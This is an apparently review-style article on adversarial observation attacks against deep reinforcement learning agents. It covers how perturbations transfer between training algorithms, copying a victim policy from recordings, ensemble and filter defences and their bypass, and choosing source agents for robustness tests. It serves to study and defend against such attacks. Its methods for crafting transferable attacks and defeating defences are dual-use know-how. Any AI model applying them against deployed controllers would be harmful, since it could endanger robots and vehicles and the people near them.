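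The minimum amount of transfer that comes from sharing a task also varies between tasks. Among the imitation learners in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, transferred attacks often did proportionally more damage on the Can and Square tasks than on Lift, but the policies were already weaker on those two tasks. The results for Dreamer agents in *ARB4WM* also show that attacks from some source agents transfer better than attacks from others, even when the agents share a task.

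The most useful missing case is the last row of the table, for example an attack from a PPO agent trained on CrazyClimber against a DQN agent trained on Pong. If this attack did as much damage as Korkmaz's attacks between DQN variants, the weakness would be common to Atari agents. If it did no more damage than noise, while an attack from a DQN agent trained on CrazyClimber still worked, the weakness would probably come from DQN training.

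To measure the effect of the task itself, researchers could train several agents with one algorithm on Pong and several on Breakout, and compute

$$(T_{\text{Pong}\to\text{Pong}} + T_{\text{Breakout}\to\text{Breakout}}) - (T_{\text{Pong}\to\text{Breakout}} + T_{\text{Breakout}\to\text{Pong}}) = 2\tau.$$

Differences in source strength and victim fragility cancel out here, as they do in the family contrast. Repeating the whole design with a second algorithm would also show whether the algorithm's advantage persists when the game changes. If it disappears, it probably comes from the features of a game that each algorithm favours, such as the bricks in Breakout. Otherwise, the algorithm must affect how a network responds to screens in general.

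## Does training with a different algorithm protect an agent?

Training with a secret or unusual algorithm probably protects an agent only against attackers who make little effort. An attacker can often work out the algorithm from the agent's actions, copy the agent from recordings of its play, or aim one attack at several algorithms at once. Stronger defences exist, but most of their tests used attackers who did not take the defence into account. A robustness test should therefore use attacks from several sources, including agents trained with the same algorithm as the target.

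### What a secret algorithm is worth

Let D_same be the victim's return drop when the source agent shares its algorithm, and D_other the drop when it does not. An attacker who picks the right algorithm with probability p causes an average drop of

$$p\,D_{\text{same}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{other}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose an attack lowers an agent's performance by 60 percent when the attacker develops it on an agent trained with the same algorithm, and by 40 percent when the algorithms differ. An attacker who guesses at random among five algorithms then causes an average drop of 44 percent, so keeping the algorithm secret reduces the drop by 16 percentage points. This reduction shrinks as p, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, rises.

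Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, showed that p can be high. They trained 50 agents with each of DQN, A2C, PPO, ACER and ACKTR, then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of up to 200 of an agent's actions. On CartPole, the classifier was right 82.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It recognized PPO in 99 percent of cases and DQN in 95 percent, but ACER in only 54 percent. If p is 82.4 percent, the average drop in the example rises to 56 percent, and keeping the algorithm secret reduces the drop by less than 4 points.

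The main test may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, so sequences from the same agent could appear in both the training and test sets. However, accuracy stayed between 72 and 80 percent when they changed the victims' learning rate, training length or network depth.

Chen and colleagues then copied victims by imitation learning, using the victim's own algorithm. In Pong, FGSM attacks computed on these copies succeeded more often than attacks computed on agents trained with other algorithms. They attribute this to agents trained with the same algorithm having more similar gradients, but report no measurements of the gradients. Some of the advantage may instead come from the copying, because the copies had imitated the victim and the other agents had not. On CartPole, a copy chose its actions with almost the same probabilities as its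 victim, while an agent trained separately with the same algorithm behaved quite differently.

A truly new algorithm would not be on the classifier's list. Chen and colleagues suggest using one as a defence but did not test it. Hiding the network's architecture may not add much protection either. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), perturbations computed on one reinforcement learning intrusion detector also helped malicious traffic get past detectors with other architectures.

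### Copying the victim from recordings

An attacker can also copy a victim without knowing its algorithm. Behzadan and Hsu used one Q-learning method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, to copy DQN, A2C and PPO2 agents (PPO2 is an implementation of PPO). Besides the usual Q-learning errors, its loss contains the term

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where a_E is the action the victim took. The margin l is 0 for that action and positive for any other, so the copy must score the victim's action clearly above the rest.

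The table gives the average number of steps in a 500-step CartPole episode at which an FGSM perturbation that fooled the copy also changed the victim's action. Each column covers copies trained on a different number of recorded steps of the victim's play.

| Victim | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
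| PPO2 | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

The A2C and PPO2 victims did not clearly fare better than DQN, although, unlike the copy, they did not learn Q-values. With 5,000 recorded steps, A2C had 11 percent fewer changed actions than DQN, and PPO2 had about the same number. With fewer recorded steps, both fared worse than DQN.

The small numbers don't show that DQN resists copying. A count can be low because few perturbations fooled the copy or because few of them transferred, and the paper does not separate the two. Each entry also comes from a single copy, with no white-box attack or random noise for comparison.

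In a separate test of lost reward, Behzadan and Hsu trained an attacker to choose when to interfere, assuming that each perturbation forced the action the attacker wanted. The attacker needed 6 to 11 interventions per episode to eliminate nearly all of the victim's return. Every count in the table except DQN's 3.3 is above that range, so the transferred attack could do serious damage if it were well timed.

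An attacker may not need recordings of the victim itself. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate cost low, where the cost counts violations such as speeding. The attacker uses 20 recorded episodes and its own practice in the same task to learn a source agent, a model of how the robot moves, and a score for how much a state differs from the safe recordings. It then looks for perturbations that would lead the source agent into states with a high score.

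The attack did about as much damage with recordings of another agent as with recordings of the victim. The median ratio of the two was 1.03 across 11 pairs of separately trained agents. On a physical robot car, the attack drove the victim off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations did so in none of five. The source agent and most victims were trained with versions of PPO-Lagrangian, so these results are weak evidence about transfer between algorithms.

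On a driving task called CarRun, victims trained with FOCOPS, another algorithm for safe control, had no violations under transferred attacks at perturbation sizes up to 0.10. At 0.10, the ordinary victim's cost reached 58.5. White-box attacks, which used the FOCOPS victims' own gradients, caused no violations either, so the result doesn't show that a mismatch between algorithms protects an agent. Fan and colleagues point out that the FOCOPS agents drove more slowly, which left them a safety margin.

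### One attack against many agents

An attacker who can neither identify the algorithm nor copy the victim can train one source agent per candidate algorithm and add up their gradients. Suppose k sources have input gradients of equal length, with gradient alignment c between each pair. The direction of the sum then has a cosine with each source's gradient of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}}.$$

When five source gradients are perpendicular, the combined gradient has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. If the victim's gradient aligns only with the gradient of the source trained with the same algorithm, the combined attack keeps 45 percent of the first-order effect of attacking with that source alone, under an ℓ2 limit. Picking one source at random would keep 20 percent on average. If the source gradients have an alignment of 0.3 with each other, the cosine rises to 0.66.

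Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, trained a network to produce such attacks. It takes the observation s and returns

$$\tilde{s} = s + \epsilon \tanh(f(s)),$$

where tanh keeps every change between −ε and ε. Training adjusts f to minimize the total return of many source agents. These agents controlled HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated robots. They varied in body mass, reward function, number of action dimensions and network depth, and learned with DDPG, SAC, PPO or NAF, a Q-learning method for continuous actions.

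Most of the experiments kept the algorithm fixed, so the results have to be read separately.

| What varied among the agents | Algorithms in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, network or action space | NAF in the main results | Training on varied sources consistently helped |
| Reward function | NAF in the main results | Transfer was hardest |
| Algorithm | DDPG, NAF and SAC | Some attacks transferred well, and training on all three did not always help |
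| Everything at once | Mainly NAF and DDPG victims | Close to white-box attacks in the main results, but not always better than simpler attacks |

The test that changed only the algorithm gives little evidence that a different algorithm protects an agent. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.2, the attack trained against SAC did more damage to DDPG than the attack trained against DDPG itself. SAC and DDPG belong to the same family, but their similarity can't explain why the SAC attack did more damage than DDPG's own. SAC may be a better agent to train attacks against, and Pan and colleagues suggest that its better exploration exposed more of the robot's weak points.

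This test didn't include PPO, and the other three algorithms all learn from replayed data, so it didn't cover transfer between on-policy and off-policy agents. The attack trained on all three had the victim's algorithm in its training, so its results don't show how well it would work on a new one. Pan and colleagues call transfer between algorithms "already strong" in one place and "not very stable" in another. Both can be true if attacks transfer well between some pairs of algorithms and badly between others, but a defender would then have to know which pairs the attacker will use.

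Pan and colleagues advise keeping the reward function secret. Walker2d agents earned reward for different target speeds, including zero, so a perturbation that stops a runner may barely harm an agent that should stand still. Pan and colleagues attribute the uneven results to both the reward function and the algorithm, but the experiments that varied every unknown at once can't show how much each contributed.

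### Ensembles of filters and ensembles of agents

A defender could combine agents trained with different algorithms and let them vote. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests an ensemble of three filters in front of a single DQN, not the ensemble of agents that its title may suggest. One filter adds random noise, another is an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds the observation), and the third keeps only the observation's main directions of variation. The DQN receives the average of the three outputs.

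In a simulated highway task, FGSM cut the mean reward from 30.6 to 5.9. The filters together raised it to 18.4, while no single filter raised it above 7.2. In a simpler merging task, the combined filters restored almost all of the lost reward.

But the attacker computed FGSM on the DQN alone, as if the filters did not exist. If A is the autoencoder's matrix of slopes and P the projection onto the main directions, a small perturbation η reaches the DQN as roughly

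$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(\eta + A\eta + P\eta).$$

The noise filter lets η through, so a third of it survives even if the other two remove everything. An attacker who knows the filters could compute the gradient through all three, or use a larger ε. The paper leaves transferred attacks and other algorithms to future work.

A newer benchmark has the same limitation. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents with several filters, but it computed the attacks on the policy without the filters and did not test transferred attacks. Some filters did more harm than the attacks. The results also show how hard it is to pick a robust algorithm, because the ranking of DQN and SAC changed with the attack. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, DQN lost 21 percent of its score under FGSM and SAC lost 3 percent, while under a many-step attack DQN lost 15 percent and SAC lost 41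 percent. However, SAC played a version with continuous controls and was attacked under a different norm limit, so its results are not directly comparable with DQN's.

The formula for combined gradients gives a rough estimate of how much a true ensemble of agents helps. If three agents have perpendicular gradients, an attacker who knows all of them can achieve 58 percent of the white-box effect on each. To win a majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only two, and can achieve 71 percent on each. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as large as it would against a single agent. The benefit is smaller if the agents' gradients are partly aligned.

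Mixing algorithms helps only if it lowers that alignment. Defenders could instead train the members to have dissimilar gradients, though *TRS* found with image classifiers that curvature also needs to be controlled. With agents, switching between members could also cause a crash, because two good policies may pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) tested an ensemble of policies against an adaptive attacker in a wireless-communication task. A victim that only kept retraining eventually collapsed. The defence instead uses several policies, selected for low correlation between their transitions. The result doesn't show whether mixing DQN with PPO would help, because the ensemble's diversity comes from how the policies behave, and the attacker learns to disrupt the victim instead of transferring perturbations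 from a source agent.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes an agent to perturbed observations while it learns, so it aims to make the agent less fragile rather than less similar to the source agent. Fan and colleagues tested their attack against adversarial training and a regularizer that penalizes an agent for acting differently when its observation changes slightly. The table gives the mean safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10; lower is safer.

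| Victim's training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against attacks that seek high reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against attacks that seek high cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| With the most effective regularizer | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training helped on CarCircle but made DroneRun victims more vulnerable. The regularizer worked on all three tasks, but it lowered the return without attack on DroneRun. Fan and colleagues report a return of 553 for the agent trained with the regularizer, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary agent.

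The attacker in these tests retrained its models on recordings of each defended victim but did not otherwise adapt to the defence. On CarCircle, the regularized victim's cost was 0.8 under the transferred attack and 7.5 under an attack that used the victim's own gradients, still well below the ordinary victim's 96.8.

Attackers can also learn to exploit a particular victim. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier methods for smoothing an agent's policy were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Researchers responded by alternately training the agent and a learned attacker, so the agent trains against an attacker that adapts to it.

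Even robust training may leave weaknesses that don't depend on the agent. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes later work by Korkmaz in which leading robust Atari agents remained susceptible to perturbations along directions that didn't depend on the policy. Changing the algorithm would not remove such a weakness. Among image classifiers, Zou and colleagues found that combining adversarial training with reward-based training raised accuracy against attacks crafted on a supervised model from 8 to 31 percent, though most attacks still succeeded.

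### Choosing source agents for a robustness test

A test should include attacks made on agents trained with the victim's algorithm and settings but different seeds. The defender can train these agents easily, and a determined attacker may be able to as well. In the invented example, where the drop is 60 percent with the same algorithm and 40 percent with other algorithms, a test that used only other algorithms would show only the 40 percent drop and miss a third of the damage. Testing only with agents from other algorithm families is the riskiest choice if attacks do transfer better within families.

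Testing only with same-algorithm sources is not enough either. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on a reward-trained classifier can do far more damage when they come from a supervised source than from a reward-trained one. Testers should therefore add sources from the same family and from other families, a copy trained on recordings of the victim, and a white-box attack. If the victim has a defence, some sources should have it too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends sources whose sensitivity is concentrated on a few pixels, because other image defences of the same type tend to be sensitive to the same pixels.

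Testers should report the damage from the worst source alongside the average. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tested 60 deepfake detectors, with 3,540 source-victim pairs per attack, and found that using a single source, or averaging over dissimilar ones, can hide weaknesses that another source exposes. Picking the worst of many noisy results exaggerates the damage, but testers can avoid this by choosing the worst source on one set of episodes and measuring its damage on another.

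Evaluations also need to measure the right kind of harm, because an agent can look robust when judged only by its drop in return. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, Fan and colleagues' strongest attack lowered the victim's return only from 256.5 to 246.7, but it raised the average number of speeding violations per episode from 0.01 to 11.93.
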